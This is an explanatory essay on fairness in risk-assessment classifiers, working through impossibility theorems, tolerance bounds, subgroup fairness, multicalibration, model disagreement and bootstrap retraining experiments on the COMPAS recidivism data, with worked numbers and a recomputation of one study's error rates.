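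If both groups had the same PPV and FNR, set at COMPAS's figures for Black and white defendants combined (61.9% and 34.6%), the FPR would be 42.6% for Black defendants and 26.1% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of 16.5 points, compared with the 21 points ProPublica found. Other shared values of PPV and FNR would change the gap but not the ratio of the two FPRs, which would stay at 1.63. With the base rates that Barenstein corrected, 43% and 30%, the ratio rises to about 1.75, so ProPublica's two-year error made the conflict look slightly milder than it was.

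A designer can choose which metric will differ between groups. If COMPAS had satisfied equalised odds at its combined error rates, its flags would have been correct for 66% of flagged Black defendants and 55% of flagged white defendants. Alternatively, a tool could have an FPR of 30% and a PPV of 62% in both groups, but it would then miss 54% of re-arrested Black defendants and 25% of re-arrested white defendants. Moving the cutoff does not remove the conflict, because the identity holds at every cutoff.

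The exceptions are narrow. If both groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the last two factors of the identity are the same for both, so the FPRs can match only if the odds match or one of those factors is zero. A factor is zero when the classifier either flags nobody who has the outcome or raises no false alarms. A classifier with no false alarms may still miss people who have the outcome, so this exception is a little wider than perfect prediction.

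In the Broward County data, $p$ is based on new arrests, not offences. If the two groups had offended at the same rate, metrics calculated from offences need not have conflicted.

### The theorem for scores

Predictive parity depends on the cutoff as well as the score. As *Fair prediction with disparate impact* points out, a calibrated score can fail it because the groups' scores are distributed differently above the cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, avoided cutoffs by working with scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

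- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

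The proof takes two steps. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average for people with it. By the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

If the groups have different odds, the only solution for both is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. With COMPAS's base rates, a calibrated score that averaged 0.60 for re-arrested defendants of both races would average 0.42 for Black defendants who were not re-arrested and 0.26 for white defendants who were not.

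Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction requires that people with the same recorded features always have the same outcome, which is implausible for future arrests. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score that also meets them may or may not exist.

Most of the theorem's assumptions favour the designer, which makes the result stronger. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how often each combination of features leads to the outcome. They also allow the features to reveal group membership, and they let the designer randomly give different scores to people with identical features. The conflict remains even under these conditions, so more data or a better algorithm would not remove it unless prediction became perfect.

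The proof requires less than full calibration. As Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem*, it uses only averages, so a score that is badly calibrated at every level would still face the same conflict if its average in each group equalled that group's base rate. The more important assumption is that outcomes are fixed, so the classifier cannot change how many people in each group have them.

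### How much room a tolerance leaves

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error $\epsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\epsilon)$ or people with the outcome average at least $1-f(\epsilon)$ in both groups, where

$$f(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\epsilon}+\tfrac{3}{4}\right).$$

The function $f(\epsilon)$ shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does, but slowly. At a tolerance of 5% it is about 0.32, so any two groups whose base rates differ by at most 32 percentage points meet the theorem's conclusion automatically. The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points, so the theorem rules nothing out for them until the tolerance falls to about 1.2%.

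Smola and Smola give a bound that is more informative at ordinary tolerances. Suppose the average score in each group equals its base rate. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means flagging the same share of each group as has the outcome. Their result then implies, for either group,

$$|p_A-p_B|\times(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}) \;\le\; \text{the larger of the FPR gap and the FNR gap}.$$

COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates add up to about 72 points in each racial group. If a classifier had the same total and flagged each group at its base rate, at least one of its error rates would differ between the groups by nearly 9 points. Bringing both gaps within 5 points would require a much better predictor than COMPAS, with error rates that total no more than about 41 points.

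However, if the classifier could flag two points too few Black defendants and two points too many white defendants, these small allowances would together reduce the gap it needed from nearly 9 points to less than 5.

The severity of a conflict also depends on the pair of metrics. Under exact equalised odds, the groups' flagging rates differ by the base-rate gap multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. For COMPAS, the base-rate gap is 12 points and the combined error rates give a $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ of 0.30, so the flagging rates would differ by less than 4 points. A tool this weak could therefore satisfy equalised odds and come near statistical parity. A more accurate tool that satisfied equalised odds would be further from statistical parity, because its $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ would be larger.

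Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made the fullest case that the exact theorems should not discourage practitioners, who rarely need exact equality. They first studied equal FPR, FNR and accuracy, and derived a formula for the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three tolerances. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, the share is 75%. But accuracy is an easy third condition, because a classifier whose FPR equals its FNR has the same accuracy at every base rate, so equalised odds and equal accuracy can hold together exactly. The 75% also includes many classifiers that do no better than chance.

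The conflict returns when PPV replaces accuracy. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and used a solver to count the combinations that satisfied the identity in both groups. Across all base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations for base-rate gaps of up to about 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%. They call these combinations feasible models, but an arithmetically possible combination may not be achievable by any model trained on the available features.

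They then used five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and census records. For each outcome and protected attribute, they ran an optimisation program to search for a set of people to flag that was 70% correct and kept the FPR, FNR and PPV nearly equal across groups. The program found such a set for at least one number of flags in 29 of 32 cases. It succeeded on a travel-time task with a 21-point gap in base rates between racial groups, but failed on a German test in Ukraine with an 18-point gap between rural and urban pupils.

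The program used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, which no deployed classifier can do. The 29 successes therefore show that suitable sets of people exist in the data, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would select them. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) partly answers this question. Its method produces classifiers that keep three metrics within chosen tolerances: PPV, the true positive rate, and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. It does not constrain the FPR, so it does not ensure both equalised odds and predictive parity.

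Flagging fewer people makes a tolerance in percentage points easier to meet, which helps explain some of the optimism. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome, and the program succeeded only when it flagged 5–10% of patients. With 30% of those flags wrong, the overall FPR was at most 8%, so one group's FPR could be several times the other's without the gap reaching 5 percentage points.

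The same thing can happen with COMPAS's base rates. Suppose a tool that flagged fewer people than COMPAS had an FPR of 15% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, with FNRs of 65% and 60%. Its PPVs would be 71% and 72%, so all three metrics would pass with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Yet Black defendants who would not reoffend would still be 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who would not. If the tool instead flagged about as many people as COMPAS did, with FPRs of 38% and 33% and FNRs of 37% and 32%, its PPVs would be 64% and 57%, and it would fail because that gap is 7 points.

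### When people respond to the classifier

All these results treat the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that a classifier will judge them. In their model, the favourable decision goes to people who appear to comply. Each person has a private cost of compliance $c$, and the favourable decision is worth $r$, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Compliance raises a person's chance of that decision from the FPR to the TPR, so a person complies if

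$$c \le r\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

In Penn and Patty's model, the base rate of compliance depends on the stakes. They first equalise the error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjust each group's stakes until the same share of each group complies. Because the groups then have equal base rates and equal error rates, predictive parity also holds.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. Making the favourable decision valuable enough to the second group raises its compliance to 50%, but the same decision then has different consequences depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty prove that these unequal stakes are unavoidable when compliance is systematically more costly in one group, meaning that at every cost level a smaller share of that group has costs below it. If the two groups' cost distributions cross,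 equal stakes can equalise compliance. But if they cross only at negative costs, which are the costs of people who would comply anyway, the designer has to penalise compliance to equalise it.

This does not refute the earlier theorems, but it changes their assumptions. It suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the classifier and change their behaviour. Penn and Patty say that it does not suit behaviour that has already occurred, such as a criminal history. It therefore describes COMPAS poorly, since COMPAS scores defendants largely on their past.

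### Averages and the people behind them

Every quantity in these theorems is an average over a group, so none depends on which members bear the errors. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* warned that two groups can have equal overall false positive rates but different rates among defendants with similar prior records.

Chouldechova's measure of harm is also an average. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, which is a year shorter. With COMPAS's FPR gap, Black defendants without a new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. But each defendant would serve either the whole extra year or none of it, and the theorem does not determine who would serve it.

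Adding more group metrics does not solve this. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a finite list of comparisons between them can be satisfied while some other comparison still fails. Their standard is demanding, since it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. On the COMPAS data, however, the two best-chosen comparisons left a difference too small to measure. Their framework does not cover individual fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish their conditions from the similarity-based fairness of Dwork and colleagues, which they describe as a stronger notion.

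Individual decisions can be unstable even when group metrics do not conflict. In the example from Marx and colleagues, if both groups are spread evenly over the four combinations of features, the four best linear rules all satisfy predictive parity, statistical parity and equalised odds, but every person's decision still depends on which of the four rules is used.

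## Proofs of how far decisions can vary under equal error rates

Two models can have identical false positive and false negative rates in every group and still make different decisions about a large share of people. Proofs show how large that share can get at a given level of error. They don't show how often such disagreement occurs, and real models may disagree far less than the worst case.

### Moving errors between people

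Suppose the outcome in the earlier invented example is reoffending. Group A has 50 reoffenders and 50 non-reoffenders, and group B has 20 and 80. A model has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in both groups.

If the model is changed to clear one non-reoffender in group A whom it had wrongly flagged, and to flag another whom it had cleared, it still raises 10 false alarms among the group's 50 non-reoffenders, so the group's FPR is still 20%. Likewise, the FNR stays the same if the model flags a reoffender it had missed and misses one in the same group whom it had flagged. Neither swap changes the confusion tables, so every metric calculated from them also stays the same, including accuracy, statistical parity and predictive parity.

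Repeating these exchanges can produce a second model that makes none of the first model's mistakes. The two models then disagree about every person whom either one gets wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by each model | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Non-reoffenders on whom the models disagree | 20 (40%) | 32 (40%) |
| Misses by each model | 15 of 50 | 6 of 20 |
| Reoffenders on whom the models disagree | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
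| All people on whom the models disagree | 50 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

These are the largest disagreements that such error rates allow. The smallest is zero, when both models make the same mistakes. If the two models' mistakes were independent, they would disagree about 32% of non-reoffenders and 42% of reoffenders. The models could also make the same mistakes in group A and entirely different ones in group B. Both would still satisfy equalised odds exactly, but only members of group B would receive conflicting decisions.

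By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS misclassified 2,147 of 6,150 Black and white defendants, or 35%. A second tool that matched COMPAS's confusion table for each race but made none of the same mistakes would classify 4,294 of the 6,150 defendants differently, or 70%. These counts don't show whether anyone could build such a tool from what is known about the defendants.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) also gives an example of ten equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same ten people. Such models can也 distribute errors differently between groups, so the paper concludes that a company can often find a model with less disparate impact that is just as accurate as its current one.

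Stable decisions do not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose a statute tells courts to flag every defendant with three or more earlier arrests. Any two clerks who apply it correctly to the same file will reach the same decision. But if 40% of non-reoffenders in one group and 20% in the other have that many arrests, the FPRs are 40% and 20%. Trained models can behave the same way. Long and colleagues illustrate this with two models that make exactly the same mistakes, so their ambiguity is zero, but are both less accurate for one group.

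### Equal accuracy with complete ambiguity

Long and colleagues extended the argument to any number of models. They proved that $m$ models, each wrong about a share $\epsilon$ of every group, can have an ambiguity of

$$\min(100\%,\; m\times\epsilon).$$

The proof constructs the models directly. With an error rate of 20%, it divides each group into five equal blocks. One model is wrong about everyone in the first block and right about everyone else, another is wrong only about the second block, and so on. Each model is wrong about 20% of each group, so accuracy is exactly equal across groups. Two such models have an ambiguity of 40%, and five have an ambiguity of 100%, because everyone belongs to a block that one model gets wrong and the others get right. At an error rate of 35%, three models are enough. (The formula needs at least two models, since one model cannot contradict itself.)

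The proposition concerns equal accuracy, which does not guarantee equalised odds. In the invented example, a model's only mistakes could be 20 false alarms in group A and 20 misses in group B. Its accuracy would be 80% in both groups, but its FPR would be 40% in group A and zero in group B. The same construction also works for equalised odds if the blocks are formed separately among reoffenders and non-reoffenders. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%, five models can each satisfy equalised odds exactly and together still give every person conflicting decisions.

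The proposition also allows any type of model, however contrived. The narrower published version, in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* by Long, Hsu and colleagues, requires more than $1/\epsilon$ models and guarantees complete ambiguity only for some datasets. For equal accuracy, the group sizes must have a large enough common divisor, so that the blocks contain whole numbers of people. People with the same recorded features must also have had the same outcome.

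This last condition shows how artificial the construction is. Where it holds, an unrestricted class includes a model that is right about everyone in the file. The proof in effect adds errors to that perfect model, for different people each time. A court with a perfect model would not consider one with 35% error equally defensible. In practice, developers choose among models such as decision trees or weighted sums, which learn from the same past cases and may make many of the same mistakes.

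### A fairness limit that creates a tie

The ambiguity can remain even when the type of model is restricted. Long and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where the classifier predicts the outcome above some threshold and the only choice is where to set it. Without a fairness limit, one threshold has the lowest error, but its Mean EO, the average of the gaps in TPR and FPR, is 0.15. Limiting Mean EO to 0.1 rules out that threshold, and two others then tie for the lowest error. These two give different decisions to anyone whose feature value lies between them.

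An invented score with four levels shows how this can happen. The two groups are the same size, and half of each group reoffends.

| Scores flagged | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | Mean EO | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 35% and 45% | 5% and 15% | 10 points | 25% |
| 3 and 4 | 15% and 30% | 15% and 30% | 15 points | 22.5% |
| 4 only | 5% and 15% | 35% and 45% | 10 points | 25% |

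The score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders better in group A than in group B. This difference produces the largest gap at the middle cutoff, which also has the lowest error. A 10-point limit on the gap rules out that cutoff, so the court has to flag either more people or fewer. The two options are equally accurate and equally fair by Mean EO, but the choice decides the outcome for everyone with a score of 2 or 3, who make up 30% of the reoffenders and 30% of the non-reoffenders in each group.

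The tie depends on the symmetry of the example and on counting both kinds of error equally. A court that considered a false alarm worse than a miss would have good reason to flag only scores of 4.

Adding a fairness limit also cannot enlarge a fixed set of models. If the court had been willing to accept any cutoff with an error of up to 25%, it could have used all three without the limit, and the choice among them would have affected the same 30% of people. The limit seems to create ambiguity because it raises the lowest achievable error from 22.5% to 25%, so the models being compared are now those with an error near 25%. Whether fairness limits make decisions less stable in practice is therefore an empirical question, and Long and colleagues also ran experiments to test it.

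### The least agreement that an error rate allows

Average self-consistency is the chance that two models drawn from the set give the same decision for a randomly chosen person. It is more informative than ambiguity about large sets of models, because ambiguity counts a person in full even if only one model gives a different decision.

Singh and Castillo proved how low it can fall. Take $K$ models with an average error rate of $\bar L$. Let $\mu = K\bar L$, which is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and let $\delta$ be the fractional part of $\mu$. Then average self-consistency is at least

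$$1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

The proof counts pairs of models. If $r$ of the $K$ models are wrong about someone, $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree about that person. For a given total number of mistakes, the number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. The $\delta$ term corrects for $r$ having to be a whole number. The table gives the resulting minimum for three error rates.

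| Number of models | 10% error | 20% error | 35% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Limit for very many | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.545 |

For two models with 35% error, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are both 0.7, and the formula gives a minimum of $1-(0.7\times1.3-0.7\times0.3)=0.30$. This matches the hypothetical rival to COMPAS that contradicts it on 70% of defendants. For very many models, the minimum approaches $1-2\times0.35\times0.65=0.545$. It rises with the number of models because two models can make all their mistakes on different cases, but a hundred models that are each wrong 35% of the time must make some mistakes on the same cases.

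Some dataset and set of models reach this minimum exactly. But a large set of models could reach it only if about 35% of them were wrong about each person. A majority vote would then be right about everyone, and nobody can predict reoffending that well. A large pool of real models must therefore share more mistakes than the worst case assumes, and agree more often. In Singh and Castillo's own study of prisons in Catalonia, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time.

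The result is still useful because it applies before anyone trains a model. In the earlier Rashomon set example, no model is wrong about more than 33% of people, so average self-consistency across a large pool of models from that set is at least 0.56. This guarantee is weak because self-consistency cannot fall much below 0.5 for anyone when there are many models.

Equal error rates do not strengthen the lower bound on agreement between models. The formula uses only the average error, and it can be applied to any part of the data. Among non-reoffenders with an FPR of 20%, the minimum agreement is 0.60 for two models and 0.68 for a very large number of models. Among reoffenders with an FNR of 30%, the corresponding minimums are 0.40 and 0.58. Equalised odds makes these minimums the same in both groups, but actual agreement can still be much higher in one group than in the other.

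### Similar people under group parity

If a model wrongly flags one non-reoffender and clears a very similar one in the same group, swapping their decisions also leaves every error rate unchanged. Equalised odds therefore does not guarantee similarity-based fairness.

Dwork and colleagues made a comparable case against statistical parity with three examples:

- In one group the most talented students go into engineering, and in the other they go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance selects the wrong people from the first group, even if it hires equal shares of both.
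- An employer deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, so that their failure seems to justify future discrimination.
- An advertiser shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of the other who are not. Equal shares of both groups see the advertisement, but clicking on it can reveal which group a person belongs to.

All three rules would violate equalised odds if the recorded outcome were talent, qualification or interest, because each selects the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. However, equalised odds can hold for a whole group without holding for its parts, just as parity can in the advertising example.

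Dwork and colleagues also worked out when similarity-based fairness leads to statistical parity. Their result uses the earthmover distance between two groups, which is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one group's mix of people into the other's. Distance here measures how different two people are for the task. If a rule treats similar people similarly, the two groups' selection rates differ by at most the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some such rule produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

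In one of their examples, a minority makes up a tenth of the population. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members have low credit scores, as do 90 of the 900 majority members. If people with low scores count as completely different from people with high scores, a lender can offer better terms only to those with high scores and still treat similar people alike. The better terms then go to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority.

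Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that group fairness and similarity-based individual fairness can be formally incompatible. If a model's scores differ by group, the smallest adjustment that achieves statistical parity must treat the same score differently for different groups. Two people who differ only in group membership can then receive different decisions. The exceptions are trivial, such as a rule that treats everyone identically.

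### Equal error rates in many subgroups

A middle course is to require equal error rates in many smaller groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows why two or three large groups are not enough. In its example, race and gender are independent, and a classifier flags all Black men and all white women but nobody else. It flags half of each race and half of each gender. If the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to race or gender, the FPR and FNR are also 50% in each of these groups. But the FPR is 100% for Black men and zero for Black women.

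Their remedy, subgroup fairness, covers every subgroup in a chosen class, such as all combinations of protected attributes. Let $\alpha(g)$ be the share of the whole population that belongs to subgroup $g$ and does not have the outcome. Let $\beta(g)$ be the difference between that subgroup's FPR and the overall FPR. For a tolerance $\gamma$, the classifier must satisfy

$$\alpha(g)\times\beta(g)\le\gamma \quad\text{for every subgroup } g \text{ in the class.}$$

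Multiplying by $\alpha$ weakens the requirement for small subgroups, whose error rates are hard to estimate. With $\gamma=0.01$, a subgroup whose non-reoffenders make up 10% of the population may have an FPR up to 10 points from the overall rate. At 2% of the population, the gap may be up to 50 points, and at 1% or less, any FPR is acceptable. A single defendant makes up far less than 1% of the population, so the definition provides no guarantee for an individual.

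No definition of this kind can cover every possible subgroup, because the people an imperfect classifier gets wrong form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that fairly simple rules can describe. They mention an existing definition that in effect treats each person as a subgroup of one, but it relies on assumptions about how people's features relate to their outcomes.

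Checking for subgroup fairness can also be difficult. With many protected attributes, there are too many combinations to examine one by one. Finding a subgroup with an unusual FPR is equivalent to predicting the classifier's flags from protected attributes among people without the outcome. Kearns and colleagues used this equivalence to prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can always succeed, even for simple types of subgroup. But ordinary learning methods often work well in practice. On a dataset about crime in different communities, an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues approximately equalised FPRs across all subgroups definable by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes and a threshold, while keeping some predictive accuracy.

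Two models can still misclassify different people within a subgroup. If every subgroup contains enough people, two models with an FPR of 20% in all of them can disagree about 40% of non-reoffenders. The algorithm can also add instability, because it produces a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. Its FPRs are equal on average over that distribution, but the decision about one person may depend on which classifier the court draws.

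### Calibration in many subgroups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to calibration. It compares scores with $p^*_i$, the true probability that person $i$ will have the outcome, given all the information available to the algorithm. A predictor is multicalibrated if, in every subgroup of a chosen collection, the people who receive a given score, such as 0.7, have true probabilities that average about that score. The formal definition allows a small fraction of exceptions.

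Multicalibration prevents a form of discrimination that ordinary calibration permits. Suppose that 80% of a community's members each have a 30% chance of repaying a loan, and the other 20% each have a 90% chance. A lender who gives everyone the average, a score of 0.42, is calibrated for the community as a whole but greatly underestimates the 20% who are most likely to repay. If one of the rules that multicalibration uses to define subgroups can identify those borrowers, their scores must average about 0.9. The rule need not use race or any other protected attribute.

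Multicalibration includes calibration within groups, so the conflict with equalised odds that Kleinberg and colleagues proved applies to it whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. They imagine a forecaster who gives every day in one city an 80% chance of rain and every day in another a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days out of ten in the first city and two out of ten in the second. Nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry, and the forecasts were excellent, but the first city's dry days had still received a much higher chance of rain than the second city's.

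Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be adjusted to satisfy multicalibration with at most a small increase in average squared error, which shrinks as the tolerance is reduced. They acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct for unfairness in the data, and that some situations may call for equalised odds as a deliberate correction.

Multicalibration still constrains the prediction for any one person only indirectly. Suppose every rule in the collection treats 100 defendants identically, but 50 have a true probability of 0.3 and 50 have one of 0.7. One predictor gives all of them 0.5, while another uses more detailed information to give each person the correct probability. Both are multicalibrated. If scores of 0.5 or higher are flagged, the first predictor flags all 100 defendants and the second flags 50, so half of them receive conflicting decisions.

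Adding more rules to the collection reduces this freedom. If the collection covers every possible subgroup, including single people, the predictor has to match each person's true probability. Two such predictors could disagree only about people very close to the threshold. If similarity between people means having similar true probabilities, their scores would also satisfy the condition set by Dwork and colleagues. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that no method can learn such a predictor from a small sample. Even for large subgroups, the number of cases their method's guarantee requires nearly triples when the smallest protected subgroup is half as large, and rises about 45-fold when the tolerance is halved.

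## Retraining experiments on the COMPAS data

In theory, equally accurate models can disagree about most people. To measure how often real models disagree, researchers train many of them and compare their decisions about the same people. Cooper et al. and Marx et al. each did this with the COMPAS data. Both teams trained their own models, so their results do not describe the commercial COMPAS score.

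### How bootstrapping works

An institution usually has one file of past cases, and a slightly different file would have produced a slightly different model. Bootstrapping imitates those other files by resampling the one that exists. Cooper and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set, which holds 20–30% of the cases.
2. Draw people from the training set at random, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the training set.
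3. Train a model on that sample.
4. Repeat the drawing and training until there are 101 models.
5. Let all 101 models decide every case in the test set, and calculate each person's self-consistency from the votes.
6. Start again with a new split, ten times in all.

With five people in the training set, one sample might contain persons 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and the next 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. With a large training set, each sample leaves out about 37% of the people and includes many others more than once. The models are therefore trained on overlapping but different data.

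Cooper and colleagues fixed the settings of each training method in advance and avoided optimisation methods that rely on chance, so that any disagreement would come from the training sample. Bootstrapping does not vary the features, the type of model or the settings, which a real developer also has to choose.

### How many defendants get unstable decisions

The version of the COMPAS data in this experiment has 6,167 defendants and 404 features, and the models predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Cooper and colleagues give the most detail on random forests, in which many decision trees vote on each case. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

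With 101 models, a value below 0.7 means that at least 19 of them predict differently from the majority. A value that rounds to 0.50 means that between 44 and 50 do. The decision for nearly a quarter of defendants therefore depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

Stability differed for other types of model. The table uses a cutoff of 0.75, for which Cooper and colleagues give exact shares. A defendant falls below it if at least 15 of the 101 models disagree with the majority.

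| Type of model | Average error, non-white and white | Self-consistency below 0.75, non-white and white |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.0% and 33.2% | 23% and 22% |
| Random forests | 36.9% and 35.9% | 54% and 54% |
| Decision trees | 38.8% and 38.2% | 62% and 64% |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, was the most accurate and the most stable method. The forests were right about more than 90% of the defendants they had trained on but only about 64% of new ones, so they had largely memorised their samples. A developer who compared the three methods would have little reason to choose forests for this data, so the study's most striking figures come from models that were less defensible than the alternatives. But even with logistic regression, between a fifth and a quarter of defendants had at least 15 dissenting models.

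More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues also trained forests on 576,978 mortgage applications from Texas, and more than a quarter of the test cases still fell below 0.75. With logistic regression on the same applications, about 1% did.

### Instability by race and by sex

Unstable decisions can fall evenly on two groups or mostly on one. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues take each possible value of self-consistency, find the share of each group at or below it, and average the differences between the groups. This measure is a form of the Wasserstein (or earthmover) distance. With 101 models there are 51 possible values, and a result of 0.10 means that the two groups' shares differ by an average of ten percentage points across those values.

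For random forests on the COMPAS data, the distance between white and non-white defendants was only 0.007. Old Adult covers 30,162 people from a United States census survey, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. On that data, the distance between men and women was 0.127, and about 28% of men fell below 0.75, compared with 11% of women. This is probably because few women in the data had high incomes, so the models could consistently predict "no" for most of them.

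The type of model also matters here, because logistic regression reduced the distance on Old Adult to 0.02. Most other tasks showed little difference between groups.

The even result for COMPAS applies only to coarse racial categories. The researchers put all non-white defendants into one group, so Black, Hispanic and other defendants could differ from one another without affecting the distance.

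### An ensemble that can decline to decide

An obvious remedy is to train many models on resampled data and use the majority's decision. Leo Breiman introduced this method in the 1990s as bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation. A simple majority still treats a vote of 51 to 50 like a unanimous one, even though two more models could reverse the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the ensemble abstain if a person's self-consistency is below a chosen minimum, 0.75 in their experiments, and leave the case to some other process.

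They tested two versions of the ensemble. The simple ensemble applies the rule to 101 ordinary models. The "super" ensemble applies it to 101 classifiers, each made by bagging 51 models, so it needs 5,151 models for each split of the data.

| COMPAS data, non-white and white | Cases left undecided | Error on decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, simple | 23% and 22% | 27.9% and 29.0% |
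| Logistic regression, super | 4% and 4% | 31.0% and 31.9% |
| Random forests, simple | 54% and 54% | 23.3% and 23.9% |
| Random forests, super | 11% and 11% | 32.3% and 30.2% |

The simple forest ensemble is wrong about fewer than a quarter of the people it decides, but it leaves 540 of every 1,000 defendants to a judge. Its error is low partly because it skips the hard cases. On Old Adult, the error was close to 40% among the skipped cases and 8% among the rest. Cooper and colleagues see this as a reason to abstain, because the models would often have been wrong about those people anyway. They do not test whether the judges or officials who receive the undecided cases would treat them more consistently.

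The super ensemble's results are more encouraging for an institution that must decide every case. Bagging alone cut the share of defendants with at least 15 dissenting classifiers from 54% to 11%, so most of the forests' instability came from relying on a single forest. Bagging is still open to the objection that it can give a defendant the same answer every time based on only a narrow majority.

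Cooper and colleagues also prove that the option to abstain cannot lower self-consistency, but the proof depends on their convention of counting an abstention as agreeing with both possible decisions. If one ensemble flags a defendant and another, trained on a different sample, abstains and sends the same defendant to a judge, the two count as agreeing, although the difference might be important to the defendant.

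### The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair

When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, the error rates of different groups were nearly equal on most benchmark datasets, "before we even try to apply any fairness interventions". They had not been looking for this result. They name Old Adult as one of two exceptions. For random forests on COMPAS, they report average gaps of 2.0 points in the FPR and 0.9 points in the FNR.

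Studies of fair classification often train a handful of models, report a large gap and show that a new method reduces it. Cooper and colleagues argue that many of those gaps are due to chance in which models were trained. If they are right, this would undermine much earlier research. Their COMPAS result also seems to be the clearest example of classifiers that nearly satisfy a fairness metric but make unstable individual decisions.

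The rates in their appendix do not support the COMPAS part of the claim. For non-white defendants, the forests have a reported FPR of 18.0%, FNR of 19.0% and total error of 36.9%. These figures cannot all be right under the usual definitions, because total error is an average of the FPR and the FNR, weighted by the shares of people without and with the outcome, and so must lie between them. Here it equals their sum, apart from rounding. The same is true for white defendants (16.0%, 19.9% and 35.9%) and for the other models and datasets.

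The reported rates therefore appear to be shares of all cases. An FPR of 18.0% would then mean that 18.0% of all non-white defendants were false alarms, whereas the usual FPR is the share of false alarms among those without a new arrest. The study's main text defines the FPR in the usual way, so the mismatch is probably a calculation error.

The published figures are enough to correct it. In each group, the base rate equals the share flagged, minus the false alarms, plus the misses. For non-white defendants this is 48.0 − 18.0 + 19.0 = 49.0%, and for white defendants it is 35.0 − 16.0 + 19.9 = 38.9%. The results for logistic regression and decision trees imply almost the same base rates, which supports this reading. The usual FPR for non-white defendants is then 18.0 divided by 51.0, or 35%, and the usual FNR is 19.0 divided by 49.0, or 39%.

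| COMPAS data | FPR, non-white and white | FPR gap | FNR, non-white and white | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests, as published | 18.0% and 16.0% | 2.0 | 19.0% and 19.9% | 0.9 |
| Random forests, recomputed | 35% and 26% | 9 | 39% and 51% | 12 |
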